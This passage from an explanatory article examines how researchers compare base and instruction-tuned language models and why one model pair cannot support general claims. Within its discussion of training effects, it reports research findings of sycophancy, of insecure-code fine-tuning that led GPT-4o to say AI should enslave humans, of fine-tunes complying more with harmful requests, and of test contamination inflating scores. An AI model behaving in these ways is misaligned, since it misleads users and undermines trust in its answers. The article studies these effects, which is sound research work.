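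| Chatbots | 5.65 → 6.41 | 0.75 → 4.54 | 0.83 → 2.16 | 2.41 → 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 4.84 → 5.78 | 0.82 → 3.81 | 0.01 → 1.25 | 1.88 → 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans, etc. | 5.73 → 6.52 | 0.76 → 4.66 | 0.41 → 1.61 | 2.26 → 4.33 | 2.36 |
| The model itself | 4.74 → 6.01 | 1.64 → 7.57 | 0.01 → 0.83 | 2.17 → 4.77 | – |

Llama's score for animals was already at the human mean, and suppression pushed it slightly above. Only the two Gemma models scored animals below the human mean before suppression. Gemma 2 2B accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the models' scores for themselves.

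For chatbots, technology and natural objects, the models' average rating moved away from the human mean. The average for chatbots had started close to the human mean, at 2.41 against 2.57, but no single model was close. Llama was about three points too high and both Gemmas were nearly two points too low. After suppression, Gemma 2 9B was closer to the human mean and Llama was further away. The overall result looks more like a general rise in ratings than a return to human views. The rise brought animals closer to the human mean because people rate animals highly.

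Scores may rise generally because a model that can't refuse also becomes more willing to affirm whatever the question proposes. None of the questions is reversed, so they can't distinguish this from other causes. The scores for human minds are weak evidence against this explanation, since they rose only from 7.00 to 7.57, which could be chance, but they also had less room to rise. A better test would be to ask the same models to what extent a mountain is durable or a fish lacks free will.

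The same doubt applies to the paper's second intervention, which pushed the models towards claiming to be conscious. It produced the same shifts, about twice as large, and raised the score for chatbots to 6.95, more than four points above the human mean. Both interventions also brought the models' answers to 95 survey questions closer to the American public's. For example, the models moved from a fairly firm no on life after death towards the public's yes. Kim and colleagues note that the second intervention moved answers in a positive direction across all the items, and a general push towards "yes" would bring a model closer to a public that tends to say yes. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that a model's view of its own consciousness causes the other changes.

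Nor is the comparison one between a base model and an instruct model. It estimates

R = T(instruct) − T(instruct with refusal suppressed),

which for animals is 4.04 − 5.59 = −1.55. D and R needn't agree. If the Gemma base models also rated animals at about 3, D would be zero and fine-tuning would have suppressed nothing. Refusal isn't purely a product of fine-tuning either, since base models refuse many harmful requests, so suppressing it may also undo part of what pretraining taught.

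In one analysis, Kim and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, looking at the internal patterns that go with refusing and with attributing minds. The angle between these two patterns widened from 100° to 110° after fine-tuning, so they became more opposed. The angle between refusal and theory of mind stayed at 86°. The pattern for mind attribution shifted only for questions about mental traits, not for questions about physical traits of the same animals and objects, which makes the finding more convincing as a description of Llama. The paper's first version, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), gave a larger widening, from 97° to 122°, but for a single layer instead of the average of all 32.

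This analysis covers only the Llama pair, which is an awkward case because Llama's score for animals was already human-like and changed least under suppression. Kim and colleagues say they lacked the base versions of the Gemma models, but Google has published them, and Gupta and colleagues used them. Researchers could measure D directly by asking all three base models the questions about fish and mountains, with worked examples and a check on how much probability falls on the answer tokens.

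### Training one thing on purpose

The most direct way to learn whether an ingredient causes a side effect is to add it. But almost any fine-tuning changes a model somehow, so the experiment needs a matched control: a copy that starts from the same checkpoint and gets the same amount and kind of training, without the ingredient. The estimate is then

E = T(trained with the ingredient) − T(matched control),

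and whatever fine-tuning does in general cancels out.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five chat models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors, gave worse medical advice and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the errors. As a control, the team trained some of the models to sound cold, and these didn't become unreliable in the same way. The errors therefore seem to come from the warmth itself rather than from further fine-tuning alone. This matters for ordinary fine-tuning because labellers may well prefer warm answers.

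In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

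Two controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so training on code wasn't enough to cause the change. Models also stayed normal when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code wasn't enough either. These examples contained the same code as the original insecure training data, and only the apparent intention behind it differed. This fits the idea that traits share a representation.

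Jiao and colleagues reported in 2025 that selfishness trained in games similarly spread to other social choices. Practice at games might change social choices by itself, so the natural control is a copy of the model trained on the same games but rewarded for cooperating.

In the helpful-only study, training base models only on maths also changed how they behaved on other topics. Without this control, comparing a helpful-only model with a base model would overstate the effect of the compliance training.

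### How close these experiments come to an ordinary recipe

All these experiments show that training a model on one trait can change another, but not that this happened in a developer's own training. Ibrahim et al. and Betley et al. started from finished chat models, not base models. They also trained on a single kind of example, whereas a developer mixes many kinds and adds further stages that may weaken or strengthen the effect. No developer would knowingly train a chat assistant to hide security holes in a user's code, as Betley et al. did.

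Gupta and colleagues came closer by fine-tuning a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Base, on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the tuned model followed wrong hints at least as often as Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 coding examples instead had about the same effect. Part of the effect probably comes from the model learning to answer in chat format at all. The tuned models also answered fewer questions correctly without hints than the Tülu checkpoint.

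A matched control in the prompt helps identify the cause of a change. Gupta and colleagues placed eight short dialogues before the question, written either as chat turns or as plain questions and answers. On questions that the base model got right in both versions, it followed the wrong hint 46% of the time after the chat turns and never after the plain version. The words were the same, so the chat roles must have made the difference, although the team hadn't planned this comparison.

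*More RLHF, More Trust?* (ICLR 2025) is the study closest to ordinary practice. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained open models with SFT and then PPO or DPO on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, and measured five traits along the way. Moral judgement improved, but stereotyping, truthfulness and the protection of private information got worse, and toxicity hardly changed. Not all five traits are clearly untargeted, because people who label answers for harmlessness presumably mark down toxic ones.

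Because the researchers ran the training themselves, nothing undisclosed happened between the checkpoints. But they varied the whole procedure, so they couldn't tell from the benchmark results alone which feature of the preference data made the models less truthful. They therefore also estimated how much individual training examples contributed to each change. These estimates are approximate, and confirming one requires removing the suspect examples and training again.

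A researcher could do the same for warmth by rewriting 1% or 10% of Tülu 3's SFT answers in a warmer tone, running the whole recipe, and comparing the result with a copy trained on the original answers. If the warm version still made more errors after DPO and reinforcement learning, that would be much better evidence that warmth has this side effect in ordinary alignment fine-tuning.

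## What a single pair can and cannot show

Even that experiment on warmth would start from one base model and follow one recipe, and adding another thousand test questions wouldn't change this.

A well-run comparison of one pair shows that the two released models differ on the measure used. If checks confirm that the tuned model was trained from that base model, the comparison also shows what one run of the fine-tuning recipe did to the base model. A single pair can't support a claim about fine-tuning in general.

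### Questions sample the test, not the training

In this invented example, an instruct model agrees with users 5 percentage points more often than its base model, with a standard error of 1 point. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary across new sets of similar questions. The difference is five standard errors from zero (z = 5), so luck in the choice of questions is a very poor explanation for it.

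For a claim about fine-tuning in general, the researcher also has to imagine drawing a fresh pair. Let *q* be the standard error from the questions and *s* the standard deviation of the true effect across recipes and model families. For the average of *m* independent pairs,

SE = √( (s² + q²) / m ).

If *s* is 6 points and the average D stays at 5, the results are as follows:

| Evidence | Standard error of the general claim | Ratio of D to standard error |
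|---|---|---|
| One pair | √(36 + 1) = 6.1 | 0.8 |
| One pair, four times as many questions | √(36 + 0.25) = 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Ten independent pairs | √(37 / 10) = 1.9 | 2.6 |

Quadrupling the questions halves *q* but barely changes the total, and no number of questions can bring it below 6. Ten pairs reduce it by two thirds. (This assumes that each pair gets its own questions. If all ten pairs answer the same ones, their errors may go in the same direction, and the standard error could be as high as 2.1.)

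A single pair provides no estimate of *s*. If *s* were 1 instead of 6, the standard error for one pair would be 1.4, and the same data would support the general claim quite well. So anyone who generalises from one pair is assuming, usually without saying so, that the effect is similar across recipes and model families. Even a correct claim about the average can mislead readers about individual pairs. If the true average is +5, *s* is 6 and the effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of pairs will show a decrease.

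In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out that results from a single checkpoint of BERT, an early Google language model, do not necessarily apply to the procedure that produced it. To measure how much results vary between training runs, they trained BERT 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. On most tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. But it beat all of them on one language task and did worse than them on reading comprehension, although small differences in the training set-up may be partly responsible.

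They also proposed a way to estimate the combined error from the choice of models and questions. The researcher repeatedly redraws both the models and the questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average difference each time. The spread of the results estimates the error. In a before-and-after comparison, the two versions of a model stay together in every redraw, which accounts for whatever they have in common. With only one pair, every redraw contains that same pair, so the method can estimate only the error from the questions.

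### Another seed

The smallest change a researcher can make to a recipe is to use another seed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned two base models three times each: OLMo-7B, an early member of Ai2's family, and T5-11B, an older Google model. Each run used a different seed and the public fine-tuning data the model's developer had used. The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases, each on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias. Thirty of the tests came from a collection of management scenarios, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

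General knowledge hardly depended on the seed. OLMo's three copies scored 45%, 46% and 45% on MMLU. Some of the biases changed far more:

| Bias | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Developer's own instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, status quo bias (preferring things as they are) | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| OLMo, endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −0.01 |
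| T5, in-group bias (favouring one's own group) | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| T5, belief bias on valid arguments | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

For the management scenarios, the team estimated that the choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 0.045. OLMo's status quo bias was about 12 standard errors below zero with the first seed and 6 above zero with the third. The true error may be larger, because the 1,000 tests for each bias are five variations on each of 200 scenarios. But even if each scenario counted as only one test, the standard error would be about 0.1, and both results would still look statistically significant. Two researchers who each used one seed could therefore have published confident but opposite findings about the same recipe.

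The variation between seeds looks large beside the biases themselves, although Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky describe it as moderate. In their published scores for OLMo, the standard deviation between seeds averages 0.10 over all 32 biases, while the typical bias, ignoring its sign, is 0.11. For T5 the figures are 0.13 and 0.09. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages still correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own instruct models.

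In the endowment effect and belief bias rows, the three seeds agree with one another but not with the developer's model, so something other than the seed must have caused the difference. One possible cause is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which the team used instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA requires less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For T5, the team also cut the training data from 15 million examples to 350,000. Under these conditions, D for T5's belief bias was about +0.13, compared with +0.53 for Google's own version. Agreement between seeds therefore supports claims only about the recipe as the researcher ran it. An imitation of a developer's recipe that uses less compute may not have the same side effects.

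### Swapping the data between base models

The team chose OLMo and T5 because fine-tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. These are the scores of the base models and the developers' instruct models:

| Bias | OLMo-7B | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

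For valid arguments, D is −0.36 with OLMo and +0.53 with T5. A researcher with only the T5 pair would have concluded that instruction tuning creates the usual belief bias, as the team's earlier study suggested, and one with only the OLMo pair would have concluded the reverse. The two pairs agree on invalid arguments, so the disagreement doesn't extend to every trait.

OLMo and T5 had different fine-tuning data as well as different pretraining, so the table doesn't show which of these caused the opposite shifts. OLMo's instruct model had trained on Tulu 2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The team therefore swapped the datasets, fine-tuning each base model on both of them with three seeds, which produced 12 models. The average belief bias on valid arguments was:

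| Base model | Tulu 2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the dataset moved the score by at most 0.03, while changing the base model moved it by about 0.3. The base model clearly determined the direction of this bias, since all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones.

To look at all 32 biases together, the team treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether models with the same base or models with the same data lay closer together. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the rest of its group and *b* its average distance from the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

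(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by dataset gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Only the grouping by base was statistically significant.

This supports the paper's conclusion that the base model matters more than the dataset, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and models with different bases 1.33, so the groups overlapped heavily. The dataset also had a significant effect when the team used scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias (0.034, compared with 0.066 for the base model).

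An overall score can also hide exceptions. All six models trained on Tulu 2 scored higher on loss aversion (caring more about a loss than about an equal gain) than all six trained on Flan, whichever base they had. With 32 biases tested, one such pattern could be chance, and OLMo's original instruct model, which was also trained on Tulu 2, didn't show the bias. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that every trait depends mainly on the base model.

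The grouping doesn't measure D directly, because it uses only the instruct models' final scores, T(instruct), and D also depends on T(base). Two instruct models with the same base might resemble each other because fine-tuning changed both in the same way, or because it left both nearly unchanged. The paper's tables give base scores for only three tests. For belief bias on valid arguments, both base models started near zero, so the base must have influenced the change. For most of the other biases, a reader can't tell whether it did.

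The team thinks pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning then brings out. That would explain how a base model can score near zero and still determine the direction of the instruct model's bias. But "pretraining" here includes every difference between OLMo and T5, such as size and architecture as well as training text.

The experiment is also limited because both base models are old and the low-rank method clearly didn't reproduce some of the original results. All the training used supervised examples, so the experiment didn't test preference training or reinforcement learning, which might depend on the base model more or less than supervised fine-tuning does.

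A second comparison partly addresses the concern about LoRA. The team used six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had trained on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by dataset, a pattern very similar to the earlier one. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. The best possible split would come up by chance one time in ten, so six models can't provide strong evidence.

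### The spread across 213 fine-tuned models

Two datasets show little about how much effects vary across the recipes people use in practice. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using 213 fine-tuned models downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these, 121 started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 92 from Google's Gemma3-12B-it.

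Yoshida and colleagues use "base model" for the model that each developer started from. The "it" in Gemma3-12B-it stands for "instruction-tuned", so that model was already an instruct model. Alibaba likewise releases the untuned version of its model separately, as Qwen3-14B-Base. Their figures therefore measure the effect of further fine-tuning on models that were already instruction-tuned, and can't be used as estimates of D. They do show how differently many fine-tuning recipes can affect the same starting model.

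The team gave every model 1,523 prompts on 13 kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and disinformation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each answer from 1 (a complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team subtracted the starting model's average score from the fine-tuned model's. In many categories, the fine-tuned models complied more on average, and the increase was fairly large for Qwen on disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. On copyright, both families became safer on average. In some other categories, the two families differed in the size and even the direction of the average shift.

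In many categories, the standard deviation across models was larger than the average shift, as in the invented example with an average of 5 and an *s* of 6. If the shifts follow a bell curve, at least one model in six shifted in the opposite direction to the average. Someone who tested one fine-tuned Qwen model picked at random could easily have got the direction wrong for Qwen fine-tunes as a whole. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that each fine-tuned model needs its own evaluation in each category.

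The spread may overstate how much unintended effects vary, because some of the models may have been trained specifically to change safety. Judging by their names in the published list, these include several models trained to refuse harmful requests and a Gemma model trained on insecure code. Others appear to have been trained for different purposes, including medicine, law and, for one Qwen model, talking like a pirate. Errors by GPT-5.6 Luna also add to the spread, and some categories are small, with only 20 prompts on politics and elections.

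The 213 models are also not independent. Seventeen of the Qwen models come from one research group and appear to be copies saved at different points in three training runs. Another 15 come from a single uploader. Among the Gemma models, three uploaders account for 30 of the 92. Treating all of these as separate recipes in the formula for the standard error would make *m* far too large. All 213 models also used adapters (small sets of additional weights, as in LoRA), so the spread could be different for full fine-tuning.

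### A training result that failed in other families

A known failure to transfer comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training targets maths scores, so they are not a side effect, but the sampling problem is the same. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and measured its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random, with a 50% chance each time, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

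Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. Rewarding wrong answers still helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random and wrong-answer rewards had little effect on the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. A researcher who had tested only the first model might have concluded that reinforcement learning improves mathematics almost regardless of the reward. Models from the same family mostly behaved alike, so adding a second Qwen model would have seemed to confirm that conclusion without testing whether it held for other families.

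The team traced part of the difference to a habit. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run any. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%, which gives the model's starting accuracy:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

After training, the share of answers with code rose above 90%, even when the rewards were random. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, a 90% share would have raised overall accuracy to 57.6, a gain of about 8 points, and a 100% share would have added only 11.5 points. So more frequent code accounts for at most about half of the 21.4 points, unless answers of each kind also became more accurate.

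In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, and this limit can favour whatever the model already tends to do. In a model from a family without the habit, training would then have nothing useful to strengthen.

Other researchers dispute that account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the split between Qwen and Llama but attributed it to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from spurious rewards also shrank to between −0.4 and 4.5 points on a 2025 competition whose problems were too recent to be in the models' training data. Part of Qwen's gain may not reflect better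 mathematical ability, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the test's prompt format probably understated the base model's initial accuracy.

A third explanation, based on gains in some models outside the Qwen family, is that stronger models generally gain more from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, settings and models. All three explanations still place the cause in the starting model, which a study of a single pair does not vary.

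The starting model can matter even within a family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the main pretraining run and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, after about 0.1% more text. Both trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. Two pairs from the same family, tuned with the same recipe, can therefore have different values of D if the developers started from slightly different checkpoints.

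### When one pair is enough

None of this matters much to someone auditing a single product. If a hospital wants to know whether a particular chat model gives worse medical advice than its base model, only those two released models matter, because its patients will never use one trained from another seed. Asking more questions is the right way to improve this audit, provided they resemble the ones patients ask. The audit covers only that version, though. A new version has to be tested again because its behavior may differ, as it did when the yes–no lean reversed between two releases of Claude Sonnet.

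One pair can also disprove a universal claim. OLMo's change from 0.04 to −0.32 is a counterexample to the claim that instruction tuning always pushes models towards the usual belief bias on valid arguments. The result doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, because all three of the team's OLMo reruns on the same dataset also had negative scores, between −0.14 and −0.26. One exception is still compatible with the claim that instruction tuning pushes most models towards that bias.

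A single pair can also help researchers find hypotheses. A researcher can measure dozens of traits in one pair and pick out the largest changes for testing elsewhere. The first estimates will tend to be too large, because chance often inflates the changes that stand out. The follow-up should therefore use new pairs and a prediction made in advance. A single rerun isn't enough. OLMo's status quo score was −0.53 with the first seed and −0.44 with the second, so one rerun would have seemed to confirm the result, but the third seed gave 0.27.

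## Testing a claim on many pairs

When a researcher tests a general claim by measuring D in many pairs, how they choose and combine the pairs matters as much as how many they measure.

### Choosing and combining the pairs

The researcher should choose the pairs, and set the rules for dropping one, before measuring the trait. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop adding pairs when the result looks good, or to find a fault in the one family that doesn't fit the result. The list should include several developers and a range of model sizes from each, and the researcher should check descent for every pair, just as they would for a single pair. They then compute D for each pair using the same questions and scoring.

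The simplest way to combine the results is a sign test, which counts the pairs in which D is positive and gives the probability of getting at least that many heads from the same number of fair coin tosses. If D is positive in nine pairs out of ten, the probability is 11/1,024, or about 1%. One extreme value can't dominate a sign test the way the count of headings dominated Mahapatra's averages. But the test counts a rise of 0.1 points the same as a rise of 30, so an effect size should be reported with it. The average D is enough when readers understand the scale, as with percentage points. When experiments use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives Cohen's *d*.

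The coin-toss calculation assumes that each pair is a fresh toss. Two sizes of Qwen aren't, because they share most of their pretraining data and fine-tuning recipe, so the second adds little to what the first has already shown. A multilevel model allows for this by splitting the result for pair *i* in family *j* into three parts:

D_ij = μ + f_j + e_ij.

Here μ is the average effect across families, *f* is how far a family departs from that average, and *e* is how far a pair departs from its family. If *f* has a standard deviation of τ and *e* of ω, then for *J* families with *n* pairs each,

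SE(μ) = √( τ²/J + ω²/(Jn) ).

Extra sizes reduce only the second term. Suppose the average D is 3 points and both standard deviations are 4:

| How 32 pairs are treated | Standard error | Ratio of D to standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As if all were independent | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 families of 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 families of 8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A set of 32 pairs can therefore give strong or weak evidence, depending on how many developers made the models. With four families, adding any number of model sizes would not bring the standard error below 2.

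A multilevel model also needs enough families to estimate τ, and most studies have few. A cruder option is to count each family once, by the direction of its overall difference, and run the sign test on the families. If all *J* families differ in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is 1/2^J, so a study needs at least five families to get below 0.05.

### 120 pairs and 10,050 human decisions

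Shapira and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 120 pairs from 23 model families, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of multi-round game: bargaining over how to split a sum of money, persuasion (a seller tells a buyer about a product's quality), negotiation over a price, and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

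At each decision, the model read the game so far and assigned a probability to each choice open to the player, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The model's score was the correlation *r* between these probabilities and the choices people made. A base model wins a comparison if its *r* is higher than its instruct version's.

With 120 pairs and four kinds of game, 480 comparisons were possible. Shapira and colleagues applied their 80% cutoff for answer-token mass and also required at least one of the two models to reach an *r* of 0.3. These are their figures for Olmo 3 7B:

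| Task | Mass, base / instruct | *r*, base | *r*, instruct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.34 | −0.10 | Base wins |
| Persuasion | 0.91 / 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Dropped for low mass |
| Negotiation | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.17 | −0.19 | Dropped for low *r* |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.39 | −0.08 | Base wins |

Across all pairs, the base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed. Shapira and colleagues then tried two kinds of task with no history: matrix games that people played only once, and choices between lotteries.

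| Task | Base wins | Instruct wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared inside the multi-round games. In the first round, before the players had any history, the instruct models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Of these leads, only the one in bargaining is too large to attribute to chance. From the second round on, the base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

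In the main comparison, where each model received its usual format, base models won 9.7 times for every win by an instruction-tuned model. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, so part of the base models' lead came from the difference in format.

### How far to trust the count

The 235 comparisons are far from independent, because a single pair can supply up to four of them and Qwen supplies 97. If they were independent, a sign test would put the probability of such a lopsided result below 10⁻⁴¹.

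The pairs also overlap in other ways. Qwen3-4B-Base appears twice, with two different instruct versions. Three CodeLlama instruct models also appear twice, once with the general CodeLlama base and once with a version specialised in Python, although a model can have only one direct parent. Another pair matches SeaLLM-7B-v2 with SeaLLM-7B-v2.5, whose names suggest successive releases rather than a base model and its instruct version. Dropping these few pairs would hardly change the totals, but a long list still needs the same checks as a single pair.

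Counting by family gives a more believable figure. The base models came out ahead in all seven of the largest families, which has a one-sided p-value of 1/128, or about 0.008. That is still good evidence, though it is about 39 orders of magnitude weaker than the naive figure. The result also doesn't depend on Qwen's many comparisons. Even if the base models won all 97 of them, they would still lead 116 to 22 in the other families.

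The filters removed just over half of the possible comparisons, and not evenly. In the persuasion game, every one of the 11 Gemma instruct models put a quarter of its probability or less on the permitted answers, so Gemma has no say there. The rule about correlation is more awkward, because it selects comparisons by their outcome. Shapira and colleagues published the totals under other cutoffs, so it's possible to see what each rule does:

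| Rules applied | Base wins | Instruct wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Mass of at least 80% | 284 | 50 | 5.7 |
| Mass of at least 80% and *r* of at least 0.3 | 213 | 22 | 9.7 |

The headline ratio of nearly 10 to 1 in favor of the base models would be much lower without the filters. But the base models also won the 245 discarded comparisons, by 167 to 78, so they would still lead if those were included.

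The evidence for the instruct models' advantage in simple choices is weaker. In the paper's pair-by-pair results for the one-shot games, no model of either kind has a correlation with human choices above 0.16, so no pair would have counted if the 0.3 rule had applied. The 57-to-14 total may come from a different calculation, but as published it is hard to reconcile with these results.

The lottery correlations are much higher, and which version does better varies by model family. Among Qwen's 32 pairs, the base model did better in 21 and the instruct model in 8, and 3 were tied to two decimal places. The instruct models' overall lead of 62 to 28 therefore comes from the other families. This difference between families would appear as a large τ in a multilevel model, but it isn't visible in the pooled count.

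Almost none of the base models that already scored 0.70 or more improved after fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B's correlation went from 0.73 for the base model to 0.69 for the instruct model, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.19 to 0.67. The high-scoring models had less room to improve, but it may also be that fine-tuning mainly taught the weaker base models how to answer a bare question about a lottery, which Qwen's base models had already learned from instruction data in pretraining.

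### Psych-201

The second large study used fewer model families but far more human data. Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201 from transcripts of psychology experiments that other researchers contributed at their request. It includes 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The experiments range from gambling tasks to judgements about whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, and the model predicts each response from everything before it.

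The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. The best (lowest) average, 1.557 for Qwen2.5-72B, corresponds to giving the human response a probability of about 21%. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues calculated Cohen's *d* between the scores of a base model and its post-trained version, then averaged the *d* values across experiments.

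In Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, the base model did better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, with an average *d* of 0.11 for instruct models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model beats one from the instruct model about 53% of the time. The effect is consistent across models, but too small to suggest that instruct models have lost the ability to model human behaviour.

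All models received plain text in the main analysis. The instruct models did even worse with their own chat templates, most of all in the Qwen3 family, so using plain text favoured them, if anything.

Among Qwen's instruct models, the gap has grown with each generation. The average *d* was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues take this to suggest that newer post-training methods widen the gap. The trend is some evidence for that, but it comes from one developer's models, and Alibaba changed its pretraining data and much else over the same period.

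Three families are too few to support a general claim, however many participants were tested. Even if all three agree, a one-sided sign test on families gives a p-value of 1/8. Families can also disagree, as an older study of GPT-3 shows. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen compared three versions of the model on subject-verb agreement, sentence acceptability and knowledge of everyday events, and reached the conclusion in their title. By contrast, in Psych-201, language tasks of this general kind are among those where post-training does the most harm. The disagreement may be partly due to differences between the tests.

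### Do instruct models predict simple choices better or worse?

Psych-201 groups its experiments into domains such as risky choice, economic games and moral judgement, and Binz and colleagues find that post-training makes models do worse in every one. Shapira and colleagues find that it makes them do better on lotteries and one-shot games. The results conflict less when separated by model family. Qwen's instruct models did worse on lotteries in both studies, but the conflict remains for Llama. The studies differ in at least two ways that could explain it.

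One is the score. A correlation doesn't change if a model's probabilities are all stretched or shifted by the same amounts, so it says nothing about overconfidence. Log-likelihood punishes overconfidence heavily. In this invented example, people receive equal numbers of three kinds of offer:

| | People who accept | Base model's probability | Instruct model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer | 20% | 0.40 | 0.01 |
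| Middle offer | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High offer | 80% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with decisions | | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Decisions predicted correctly | | 70% | 70% |

The instruct model has the higher correlation because it puts the offers in the right order and the base model doesn't. But its log-likelihood is worse, because it gave a 1% probability to things people did 20% of the time. On these figures, Shapira and colleagues would judge the instruct model better, while Binz and colleagues would favor the base model.

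Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring accuracy on the experiments with discrete choices. If post-training only made a model more certain of the answer it already favoured, its top choice would stay the same and its accuracy wouldn't fall. Post-trained models were also consistently less accurate, so extra certainty can't be the only cause, which is all they claim. The result doesn't show how much of the *d* of 0.11 comes from certainty and how much from wrong predictions.

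The other difference is whether the models see the person's earlier responses, and it may matter more. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per participant, so nearly every prediction comes after a record of what the same person did earlier. This record works like a set of worked examples, showing the base model the format and both models the person's habits. Shapira and colleagues' lotteries and one-shot games have no such record, and neither do first rounds.

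Plečko and colleagues found something similar with bare questions about the US population. Every model family they tested did poorly, but the instruct version equalled or beat its base model overall in each family, and on several tasks fine-tuning raised the score from zero. In the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families, fine-tuning lowered the score on a few tasks.

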